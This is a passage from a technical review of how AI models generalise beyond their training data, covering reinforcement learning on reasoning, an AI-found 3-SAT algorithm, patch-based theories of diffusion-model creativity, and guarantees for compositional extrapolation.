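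Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model gives solutions it could already reach. In contrast, they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could add new ways of reasoning. *The Invisible Leash*, another 2025 paper, takes a similar position on reinforcement learning.

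Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

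The measured boundary depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. At each word, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely options that together made up 95% of the probability. A solution that needed any of the discarded words therefore had zero chance of being sampled, even though the softmax gave it a positive probability.

Even if reinforcement learning only makes familiar steps more likely, it can greatly raise the chance of completing a long solution. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, that chance rises to 36%. Every step was within the base model's empirical support, but the whole proof was outside it for any realistic number of samples k. Whether this counts as a new ability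 depends on whether we look at the steps or the whole proof.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested how well such gains carry over to different mathematics problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Then they tested three kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
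| Harder problems of the same type | Count rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an 8-sided one | Often a clear improvement |
| Two skills at once | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after training on integer divisors and polynomial roots separately | Little or no improvement in most cases |
| A new strategy | Count all possible words and subtract the invalid ones, after training on problems that suit listing cases | Accuracy usually near zero |

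On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the training difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points respectively. Generalisation was also limited within a single skill, as accuracy on the hardest problems about common divisors stayed at 3% even when the training included every easier level.

After learning two skills separately, the model could rarely use them together. For example, training raised accuracy on a polygon task from 13% to over 80%, but accuracy on problems that combined this skill with another improved much less. Reinforcement learning could also make a model less flexible. On one set of matrix problems that required a new strategy, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%.

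These results support the view that reinforcement learning extends familiar methods more easily than it produces new ones. But the test problems were new only relative to the 1,000 training problems, and similar ones could have appeared in Qwen's pretraining. The model is also small and dates from before 2026, so its failures do not show what the strongest current systems can do.

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning adds abilities. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Sun and colleagues cite it as suggesting that the method works best where the base model struggles at first, but they found no consistent pattern like this themselves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on tasks in a planned order, called a curriculum,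 can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

The dispute remains open, partly because the two sides can both be right about different training methods. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might do more. Proving that a base model lacks an ability is also difficult. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%, which may be enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

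### An algorithm that was new to the literature

Mathematical results from 2026 provide a different kind of evidence, because a correct solution to an open problem cannot be a copy of a published solution. One example concerns 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every condition in the formula holds. Each condition joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or y or not z". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible settings to check.

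Better algorithms can avoid checking every setting, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied a limit on how much time they could save. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The hypothesis stated that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Researchers used this assumption to show that many other problems were hard too.

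In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the formula's size, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O hides a constant factor. To compare this with 2^(cn), divide the exponent by n, which leaves that constant times log log n/√(log n). This ratio approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, it is about 0.97 for a million variables.

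The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's best version tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result also doesn't give faster algorithms for every hard problem. Fortnow notes that it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

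Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm also counts how many settings make the formula true, which is a harder problem. The result has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

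This is strong evidence that language models can produce correct results beyond the published literature. The literature contained no solution to copy, and much of it assumed the hypothesis was true. A system that returned the closest published answer would have given another 2^(cn)-time algorithm. The result also shows why failures in small controlled models are a poor guide to the limits of larger ones. Zhao and colleagues' models could not apply the same letter operation twice unless they had seen that pair in training, while Claude produced a long argument that specialists had not found.

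It is less clear whether the individual steps were new. A proof can combine known techniques in a new way, much like an unseen combination of shape and colour. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including work on tensor networks and on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, but the list does not show which steps the model took from earlier work and which it devised. The companies have not disclosed the models' full training data, so outsiders cannot check how close the nearest examples were. If the necessary techniques were already in the literature, that could help explain why two companies' models found similar results at about the same time.

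Proof checking also makes rare successes much more useful. In many tasks, a high pass@k has limited practical value because someone still has to find the correct answer among the k attempts. A formal proof checker can do this automatically. If one attempt in a million produces a valid proof, ten million attempts will almost certainly include one. Published successes therefore do not show how reliably a model solves new problems. Earlier in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

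Fortnow still expects some problems to be beyond current AI. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years. But he believes that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI will not discover on its own. The 3-SAT result cannot show whether AI can discover such techniques while it is unclear where the steps in the result came from. A direct test would be to remove every use of a technique from a model's training data and then give the model a problem that requires it. Only the developers of the models behind these results have the data needed to run this test on them.

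## How do diffusion models make new images?

Outsiders cannot trace which steps of the 3-SAT proof came from a language model's training data. Researchers can get much closer to tracing the output of small image generators, because they know every training image and have a formula for the score that fits those images best. A diffusion model that matched this formula perfectly would only reproduce its training images, yet trained models routinely generate new ones.

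### Why a perfect fit would only copy

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from what the noise does to a finite training set. At each noise level, the standard method shrinks every training image xᵢ by a factor a and adds noise with variance σ² = 1 − a². As a falls from 1 to 0, the images fade into pure noise. The noisy data form one cluster around each shrunken image, and the score of this mixture is

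s(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) (a xᵢ − x) / σ²,

where x is the current noisy image and the weights are

wᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − a xᵢ|²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − a xⱼ|²/2σ²).

No other function has a lower training loss. Each term pulls x towards one training image, and its weight wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy copy of that image. The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the images closest to x.

Suppose there are only two training images, one all white (every pixel +1) and one all black (every pixel −1). If S is the sum of the pixel values in x, the white image has e^(2aS/σ²) times the weight of the black one. With a = 0.5 and S = 2, white gets 94% of the weight. The pull towards white then raises S, and at S = 5 white has 99.9%. As the noise level falls, even a small positive S gives white almost all the weight, and every pixel ends up white. The same feedback occurs with a million training images, so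 the sampler always finishes at one of them.

A diffusion model can therefore make a new image only if its network's estimate of the score differs from the optimal score in a useful way. Such differences can produce images inside or outside the training support.

### Mosaics of familiar patches

Kamb and Ganguli argue that diffusion models can make new images because some common networks cannot represent the optimal score. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. The score at each pixel then depends only on a patch around it, a property called locality. The network also treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called equivariance.

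They then worked out the best score that a network with these limits could reach. With equivariance alone, the sampler could produce any training image shifted to any position. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different training images, but each patch would stay where it was in the original. With both, any training patch can appear anywhere. For the pixel at position k, the best score becomes

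s(x)ₖ = Σ w_P (a P₀ − xₖ) / σ²,

where the sum runs over all patches P in the training images and P₀ is the pixel at the centre of P. The weight w_P has the same form as before, but it compares P only with the patch of x around position k. Two distant pixels can therefore settle on patches from different training images.

Kamb and Ganguli proved that if this process converges, each pixel in the finished image has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch closest to that pixel's surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

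The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3×3 pixels. Each pixel takes the colour of whichever training patch is closer to the patch around it, so every pixel in a finished image must have the majority colour of its surrounding 3×3 patch.

Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide pass this test. The patch centred on a black pixel at the edge of such a stripe has six black pixels and three white ones. A stripe one pixel wide fails because each patch centred on it has only three black pixels. A black square on a white background also fails, because the patch centred on a corner pixel has four black pixels and five white ones. But a 4×4 square without its corner pixels passes. On a canvas 32 pixels wide whose opposite edges join, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes pass, all from two training images.

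The training distribution contains only two images, one all black and one all white, so the striped pictures lie outside its support. Their parts match the training data only loosely. Each pixel copies the centre of a training patch, but the patch around it may not occur in either training image. For example, a patch with six black pixels and three white ones is only closer to the all-black patch than to the all-white one.

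### Predicting a trained network's pictures

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 objects and faces. They ran the formula and the trained network from the same starting noise, using a sampler that adds no fresh noise, and compared the two resulting pictures pixel by pixel.

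The formula's images closely matched the networks' images. The median r² (the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounted for) was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of the four datasets, and about 0.9 for the other networks. The formula needs no training, but it needs a patch size for each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli calibrated to the trained networks. The patches shrink as the noise falls, so the broad layout forms before the details.

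Position also mattered. Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros, which gives pixels near the border a clue to their location, and the formula had to account for this. For faces, the U-Net's pictures were closer to those from the version of the formula that keeps patches at their original positions, plausibly because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the training photographs.

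The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs the rest already has.

Many diffusion models also use attention, which breaks the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of the image influence each other directly. On CIFAR-10, the formula's median r² for a U-Net with attention was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the optimal score, which only copies training images. The network with attention often seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic and smooth the background, but the theory does not explain how. Working at about the same time, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) also concluded, in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*,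 that combining denoised patches accounts for a significant part of how image diffusion models generalise.

### Is the architecture responsible?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the network's locality comes mostly from the data rather than from its convolutions. They found that the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, also relies mainly on nearby pixels. In ordinary images, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so they are more useful for removing noise. On specialised image collections, the patterns of dependence looked very different.

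The images a diffusion model makes depend on its architecture as well as its training data. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with four shrinking steps, which widen the area that influences each pixel, mostly copied training photographs, while a version with two produced badly distorted faces.

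Locality explains only part of how diffusion models make new images. When Levine and Weiss gave a network fewer internal channels but kept the same area of the image influencing each output pixel, the generated faces became blurry. They also trained networks without convolutions, in which every pixel can influence every other. A network with 1,000 units per hidden layer copied its 1,000 training images, while networks with 500 or 100 units produced new but less detailed images. A network can therefore fail to copy for many reasons, and only some of them lead to good images.

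Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, add that a network can match the optimal score in one region and differ from it in another. In d dimensions, random noise with standard deviation σ nearly always has a length close to σ√d. The noisy versions of each training image therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and training provides almost no information about the score outside these shells.

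They tested this with large transformers trained on ImageNet. Inside the shells, larger models came closer to the optimal score. When they added noise to a training image and used the largest model to remove it, they got the same image back at most noise levels. But when sampling started from pure noise, the path soon left the shells, and outside them larger models were further from the optimal score.

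In another experiment, Song and colleagues computed the target score from a small, fixed set of images but trained the network to match it at noisy versions of many more images. The wider the region covered by training, the more the network copied, whatever its architecture. The network can therefore produce new images partly because training leaves some of the space of noisy images uncovered. Song and colleagues use "extrapolation" to refer to this uncovered region, not to factor values beyond the training range. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why the network performs so well there.

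### Drawing more objects than in training

The patch theory does not cover requests with several parts, such as a list of places where objects should appear. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends it with a local conditional score, whose value at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and one or a few parts of the request. For a request that lists locations, these would usually be the pixels and locations near that pixel.

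Bradley proved that one form of this property is equivalent to a simple kind of composition. Suppose that condition cⱼ controls its own region of pixels, xⱼ, and that no two regions overlap. The distribution is compositional in this sense if it is a product:

p(x | c₁, …, cₖ) = p(x_rest) · p(x₁ | c₁) · … · p(xₖ | cₖ).

Here x_rest stands for all the pixels that no active condition controls. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the score is the gradient of that sum. For a pixel in region 1, only the term log p(x₁ | c₁) changes with the pixel's value, so the other regions and their conditions don't affect its score. Conversely, if the score in each region doesn't depend on the other regions or their conditions, the log-density must split into separate terms, and the distribution is a product. Adding noise preserves the product form because the noise affects each pixel independently.

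A local conditional score explains how a model could draw seven objects after training on at most three. Each region of the requested image either contains an object or does not, and training covers both cases. The model would apply the same learned rule in seven places.

Real scenes are only roughly compositional, since objects can cast shadows or partly hide one another. Bradley proved that an approximate product has an approximately local score, and that the approximation improves as the noise increases. The approximation is therefore most accurate early in sampling, when the noise is strong and the model determines the number and positions of objects.

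Bradley tested the idea on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. All the models were U-Nets, but they received the locations in different ways. The table lists the largest number of objects at which each model still succeeded at least sometimes, as judged by an automatic classifier.

| How the model received locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
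|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one object at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, local architecture | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of coordinates, local architecture | Not tested | 9 | Not tested |

The model with the full grid was trained on images of one to three objects and could generate up to seven. At high noise, its score at a pixel depended mainly on nearby locations in the request. In the two models that failed, the score either did not depend on the requested locations or depended on distant ones. Across a wider set of models, saved at several points during training, those with more local scores also generalised to more objects.

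This correlation could have another cause, so Bradley changed the architecture to force the score to be local, keeping the training data and the form of the request the same. The model that had stopped at two objects now reached nine, and even a version trained on single objects reached five. This is strong evidence that locality can produce the generalisation, at least where each part of the request belongs to a particular place. However, a model only had to succeed sometimes to be credited with a given number of objects, so these results do not show how reliable the models are.

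Text prompts are harder to fit into this scheme, because a word such as "watercolour" affects the whole picture. Bradley examined SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, with a prompt that asked for a horse, a dog and a cat in separate positions. Each word had nearly the same influence everywhere in the image, and the model rarely placed all three animals correctly.

A prompt could still be compositional in the network's internal features, for instance if style and content affected different features. In theory, the average changes that a style word and a content word cause would then be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of zero. In SDXL, the similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 for words from different categories, such as an animal and an art style, and 0.41 to 0.47 for words from the same category. The similarity was lower for different categories, as expected, but still well above zero,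 and Bradley calls this evidence only suggestive.

### Why familiar attributes recombine

Work on how models learn to recombine attributes goes back to *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), in which Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations: large red circles, and the three that differ from them in one attribute (small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles).

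The model learned the training combinations first. It learned the combinations one attribute away from a training example around the 20th pass through the data. It learned the small blue triangle, two attributes away, rather suddenly around the 40th. Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by the way the probabilities of getting each attribute right multiply. If a model gets each of three attributes right half the time, independently, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% per attribute, this rises to 73%. Steady improvement in each attribute can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly.

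In another training set, the only small objects were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training with large blue triangles added did not correct this. Jeong and colleagues caution that studies like this one, with a single object and continuously varying attributes, cover the possible combinations more densely than real data would.

These experiments show when recombination happens, but they don't explain why a model learns the intended rule rather than another that fits the same data. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that the intended rule is usually the simplest one. They trained a diffusion model on 200,000 pictures of circles that varied in size, circle colour and background colour, with two options for each. Again, the training data covered one reference combination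 and the three that differ from it in a single attribute. The model drew all four missing combinations well.

Demirel and colleagues call this reference coverage, and it does not determine the missing combinations without a further assumption. Ge and colleagues assume that, of all the models that fit the training data, the correct one is the simplest by some measure of complexity. If the correct model is simpler than every wrong alternative by a fixed margin, a training method that penalises complexity finds it, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n training examples.

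Complexity was measured in a small, separate network rather than in the diffusion model itself. This network was trained to return the three numbers it received, using only inputs close to the four training combinations, but it also gave the right answers near the other four. More than 100 comparison networks learned to answer correctly near the training combinations and wrongly near the others. These networks had a larger sum of squared weights than the original network.

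The result fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because the comparison networks had to fit extra data with mostly arbitrary answers, and we would expect that to require larger weights. The failure Okawa and colleagues reported also shows that the simplest rule need not be the intended one, since "small objects are triangles" is a simple rule too.

### Continuous and discrete outputs

The training objective also affects recombination. Farid and colleagues varied the differences between MaskGIT and the diffusion transformer one at a time, and traced MaskGIT's poor results on new combinations mainly to its discrete codes.

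The diffusion model succeeded with both a continuous and a discrete compressor, so the compressor that turns pictures into codes was not the cause. The diffusion loss was not essential either, because replacing the codes with continuous values from a mixture of bell curves brought a large improvement, and adding a diffusion loss brought only a smaller one. One relevant difference is that continuous values can be close to one another, while code 17 is no closer to code 18 than to code 900.

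Farid and colleagues then also trained MaskGIT to predict its own continuous internal values for the hidden parts of a picture. It still chose its output from the list of codes. It became clearly better at new combinations, but not as good as the continuous models. Fewer of its internal components responded to several attributes at once.

The pattern also appeared in driving videos. Farid and colleagues removed left and right turns at one time of day from the training data, then trained two versions of the same video generator. The continuous version produced the missing combinations 2.6 and 3.1 times as often as the discrete one, although both versions had modest success rates. The team speculates that smoother training signals make it easier for a network to keep the attributes separate.

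### Could these mechanisms draw a larger disc?

All the successes in this section involve parts or values that appeared in the training data. Bradley's models come closest to extrapolation, since seven objects is beyond the training range of one to three. But the request marks seven places on a grid, and each place is either occupied or empty, as in training, so the request can be described as an unseen combination of values the training data contained. A model given only the number 7 would not have these locations, and local scores do not explain how it could work out a layout from the number.

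The patch theory can rule out extrapolation along a single factor, such as brightness. Every pixel in a finished mosaic has the value of some training pixel, so a model that followed the theory exactly could not draw a disc brighter than any in its training data.

It is less clear whether a model can combine training patches into a disc larger than any it was trained on. Over a distance of two pixels, the edge of a disc of radius 20 curves away from a straight line by 0.1 pixels, and the edge of a disc of radius 25 by 0.08 pixels. The difference is so small that small training patches could supply the whole edge of the larger disc. But the overall shape forms early, when the patches are large, and no large training patch contains an outline that curves so gently. This would fit the squarish discs that Sethi and colleagues' models drew beyond their limit, though those models were transformers,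 which are only approximately local.

Continuous outputs are not enough either. Sethi and colleagues' diffusion models had them but could not accurately draw discs more than a few pixels beyond the training range.

Of these explanations, only a preference for simplicity could in principle account for extrapolating a single factor, such as size. "Draw radius r" is a simpler rule than "draw radius r, but never more than 20". However, which rule is simpler for a network depends on how the request is encoded. Sethi and colleagues' models extrapolated size far better when it was given as plain numbers than as sines and cosines of many frequencies. Ge and colleagues' theorem would apply to the larger disc only if the simplest network that fits the training discs also continued the size rule. The theorem assumes this, and their experiments tested only unseen combinations.

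## When is extrapolation guaranteed?

Ge and colleagues' guarantee depends on the correct model being the simplest. Other guarantees depend on different assumptions, but all require an assumption that connects unseen cases to seen ones.

### Three cells that determine a fourth

Suppose a room has two lamps. Someone measures the brightness at one spot with both lamps off, with only lamp A on, and with only lamp B on.

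| | Lamp B off | Lamp B on |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp A off | 10 | 30 |
| Lamp A on | 40 | ? |

Let f(a, b) be the brightness, where 1 means on and 0 means off. If each lamp adds a fixed amount of light, whether or not the other is on, then

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 40 + 30 − 10 = 60.

But the lamps might affect each other, for example because they share a weak battery. The formula then needs an interaction term:

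f(a, b) = 10 + 30a + 20b + γab.

The term γab is zero in all three measured cells, so the measurements fit any value of γ. They therefore cannot determine the brightness with both lamps on, which is 60 + γ. Measuring the three cells more precisely would not help.

The answer also depends on the scale on which the effects add. If the numbers came from removing two tinted filters from a window, the effects would multiply, and the missing value would be 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. This is the additive rule applied to the logarithms of the values.

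A generator has to get a whole distribution right, and Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, proved a version of the rule for distributions. They assume that

p(x | a, b) = exp(−E₁(x, a) − E₂(x, b)) / Z(a, b),

where each attribute has its own function E, called an energy, and Z makes the total probability 1. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x | 1, 1) = log p(x | 1, 0) + log p(x | 0, 1) − log p(x | 0, 0) + constant,

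so three distributions determine the fourth. One of their examples has four equally wide Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). If the last one is missing from the training data, the formula puts it in the right place, because (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1).

Mahajan and colleagues also proved that the assumption determines only those combinations reachable by adding and subtracting training combinations in this way. Suppose the training data contain red and blue circles and squares, and green and yellow stars and triangles. No such sum gives a green circle, because the two groups share no colour or shape. Adding green squares would connect the groups and make all 16 combinations of colour and shape reachable.

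The number of combinations needed grows much more slowly than the number of possible ones. If there are m attributes with d values each, and d is large enough, then 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations determine all the others with probability above 1 − 1/c. For five attributes with 100 values each and a probability of 90%, the formula gives about 19,000 of the 10 billion possible combinations.

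### Additive decoders

The attributes in these examples have labels. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied the harder case in which a model receives only pictures. An encoder network reduces each picture to a few numbers, called its code, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from them. The theory assumes that the real pictures come from an unknown "true" decoder f applied to the true factors z. A decoder is additive if

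f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … ,

where each block z₁, z₂ and so on contains the factors of one object, such as a ball's horizontal and vertical position. Each part of the decoder draws one object, and the picture is the sum of the parts.

The theorem requires the true and learned decoders to be additive and smooth, and to produce different pictures for different factor values. The code must have as many numbers as there are true factors, and the model must reconstruct the training pictures perfectly. The factors must also vary continuously, which excludes a set of discs whose radii are all whole numbers.

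Another condition is that the true decoder is sufficiently nonlinear, meaning that the first and second derivatives of its parts are linearly independent. If a picture depended linearly on two factors z₁ and z₂, the model could mix them up, because a code made of z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ would work just as well and the decoder would still be additive.

The training support must be connected, so that a continuous path within it joins any two training cases. Otherwise, the first number in the code could describe the left ball in one region and the right ball in another. Each part must also be injective, meaning that an object never looks the same for two different values of its factors.

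Under these conditions, each learned part produces the same images as one of the true parts, plus a constant image. The constant images sum to zero, so they cancel out in the full picture. Since each part is correct for every value that its object takes in training, the sum is correct for every combination of those values. Lachapelle and colleagues call the set of these combinations the Cartesian-product extension of the training support.

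A code that matches the true factors guarantees extrapolation only if the decoder is also restricted. Suppose the code gives the exact height of each of two balls, but the decoder has an extra term that erases one ball whenever both are high. If no training picture shows both balls high, this term does not affect the training loss. It plays the same role as γ in the lamp example, and requiring the decoder to be additive rules it out.

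### Two balls and an L-shaped support

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of two balls that moved up and down at fixed horizontal positions. The 20,000 training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half. Plotted with one ball's height on each axis, the training data therefore cover an L shape, and the Cartesian-product extension fills in the missing quarter. In other experiments, the balls moved horizontally as well as vertically but never overlapped.

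The team trained an additive and a non-additive decoder ten times each. The table shows the average match between the codes and the true positions, where 100 is a perfect match, and the standard error of each average.

| Pictures | Additive | Non-additive |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement, inside the L | 91.5 ± 3.6 | 70.6 ± 5.2 |
| Vertical movement, both balls high | 89.5 ± 5.0 | 73.7 ± 4.6 |
| Free movement, independent positions | 92.2 ± 4.9 | 53.9 ± 7.6 |
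| Free movement, dependent positions | 99.9 ± 0.02 | 78.1 ± 2.9 |

The first two rows use a rank correlation and the last two use a different measure, so the two pairs are not directly comparable. Both decoders reconstructed familiar pictures with very small errors, so a held-out test would hardly have distinguished them. On pictures with both balls high, the additive decoder had a clearly lower reconstruction error. In the runs with the median code score, only the additive decoder could draw two high balls.

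Much of the spread in the additive decoder's results comes from a few bad random starts, and most of the other runs matched the factors almost perfectly. In the worst run with vertical movement, the code split into separate regions even though the training support was connected. The theorem applies to a model that meets its conditions and fits the data perfectly, but it does not guarantee that training will find one. Restricting one ball to the bottom or top quarter of its range split the support into two pieces, and the additive decoder's average score fell to 69.5.

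### What additivity leaves out

Additive decoders cannot represent occlusion. If one ball moves in front of another, some of the hidden ball's pixels change even though its position does not, so the picture is no longer a sum of separate parts. The theorem also excludes scenes with two indistinguishable objects, because swapping them gives the same picture. The Cartesian-product extension can also include impossible scenes. If two balls on a line have appeared at positions 1 and 2, and also at 2 and 1, the extension includes the scene with both balls at position 1.

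Even a disc's colour and size are not additive in pixel space. Suppose the training data contain a small red disc, a small blue disc and a large blue disc, each on a black background. The additive rule predicts the large red disc by adding the small red image to the large blue one and subtracting the small blue one, which gives a small red disc inside a blue ring. Yet diffusion models recombine colour and size in simple pictures, so this theorem cannot explain all their successes.

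Mahajan and colleagues call additive decoders restrictive, partly because they produce only one picture for each combination of factors. Additive energies allow a distribution of pictures for each combination. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) relaxes additivity in another way, by allowing interactions between factors up to a chosen order, and includes results on compositional generalisation. Allowing interactions generally means that more combinations have to appear in training. With three yes-or-no factors, four well-chosen combinations out of the eight determine an additive function. If any two factors can interact but there is no separate three-way effect, seven are needed.

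### A peacock eating ice cream

In *SEDGE*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid assuming a particular form for the function. They start from assumptions about which features of a picture determine whether it meets each specification in a request. In their example, a peacock eating ice cream, the specifications are "peacock" and "eating ice cream", which have both appeared in the training data but never together.

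The model has arrows from features to specifications, so the features determine how likely a picture is to meet each specification. Once all the features are known, learning that a picture meets one specification gives no further information about whether it meets the other. Whether a picture enters the training set depends only on the specifications.

Suppose two specifications depend on separate, independent groups of features, A and B. The new distribution is then identifiable, because

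p(A, B | both specifications) = p(A | first specification) · p(B | second specification),

and the training data determine both factors on the right. A generator can draw each group of features separately and put them together.

The peacock is harder because both specifications depend on the beak. If s is the shared feature, its distribution in the target pictures is proportional to

p(s | peacock) · p(s | eating ice cream) / p(s).

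These probabilities cover all possible pictures, including those missing from the training set. Zhang and colleagues proved that the new distribution is generally not identifiable, because the training data give only the probabilities among pictures that exclude peacocks eating ice cream.

They also showed that a generator can still construct individual valid examples. This requires a value of the shared feature that occurs with each specification separately. For instance, the training data might contain peacocks with visible beaks and chickens with visible beaks eating ice cream. A generator could fix a visible beak, then take the remaining peacock features from the first group and the remaining ice cream features from the second. Under the model's assumptions, the result has a positive probability of being a peacock eating ice cream, although it may be an unusual one. If the only ice cream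 eaters in the training data were people, the generator would have no shared beak to start from.

To recover the whole distribution approximately, Zhang and colleagues make what they call a conservative assumption, that cases missing from the training data are rare, both among all pictures and among those that meet each specification. They then replace the unknown probabilities with those from the training data.

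This assumption is too weak to justify the conclusion, because every target picture is one of the missing cases. A group can be a tiny share of all pictures and still make up nearly all of the target. In the example below, the two specifications are independent within each row.

| Beak | Share of all pictures | Of these, peacocks | Of these, eating ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared with ice cream | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
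| Clean | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Hidden | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| None | 49.9% | 0% | 100% |

If the training set leaves out only peacocks eating ice cream, it lacks about 0.1% of all pictures, 0.25% of the peacocks and 0.2% of the pictures of eating ice cream. The conservative assumption therefore holds well. But 99% of the peacocks eating ice cream have smeared beaks, and the method would draw them all with clean beaks. Its pictures would be valid but badly misrepresent the distribution. The approximation needs a further assumption, such as that the missing cases do not share features that are rare or absent in training.

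In a synthetic test with three features and two specifications, Zhang and colleagues found that their method came closer to the unseen distribution than four alternatives that ignored or reversed parts of the structure. They gave the method the correct structure, so the test shows how useful that knowledge is, not whether a model can discover it. In an image test, they judged their 1.6-billion-parameter model better than the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image and comparable to GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence of extrapolation because they presented example pictures without scores and the model used pretrained components.

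### Values beyond the training range

Recombining values seen in training cannot produce a disc of radius 25 if the training radii stop at 20. The Cartesian-product extension contains only values that have already occurred, and SEDGE requires every specification to have appeared in training. Generating values outside the training range requires an assumption about how the relation continues there.

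Knowing the form of the function helps most directly, as it did for the dynamical systems that Göring and colleagues studied. But even when the form is right, small errors grow with distance. A straight line that is 0.1 too low at x = 5 and 0.1 too high at x = 20 is 0.5 too high at x = 50.

A symmetry can make a new case equivalent to a familiar one. A network that treats all positions alike can handle a familiar pattern in a new place, but treating positions alike gives it no rule for making the pattern larger. The symmetry also has to hold for the data. Rotation can change which digit an image shows, for example, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

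If a relation repeats with a known period, data from one full period determine it everywhere. In the rotation tests of Sethi and colleagues, the periodic input helped but did not guarantee success, because the training angles covered only 270 of the 360 degrees.

### Turning a new value into a new combination

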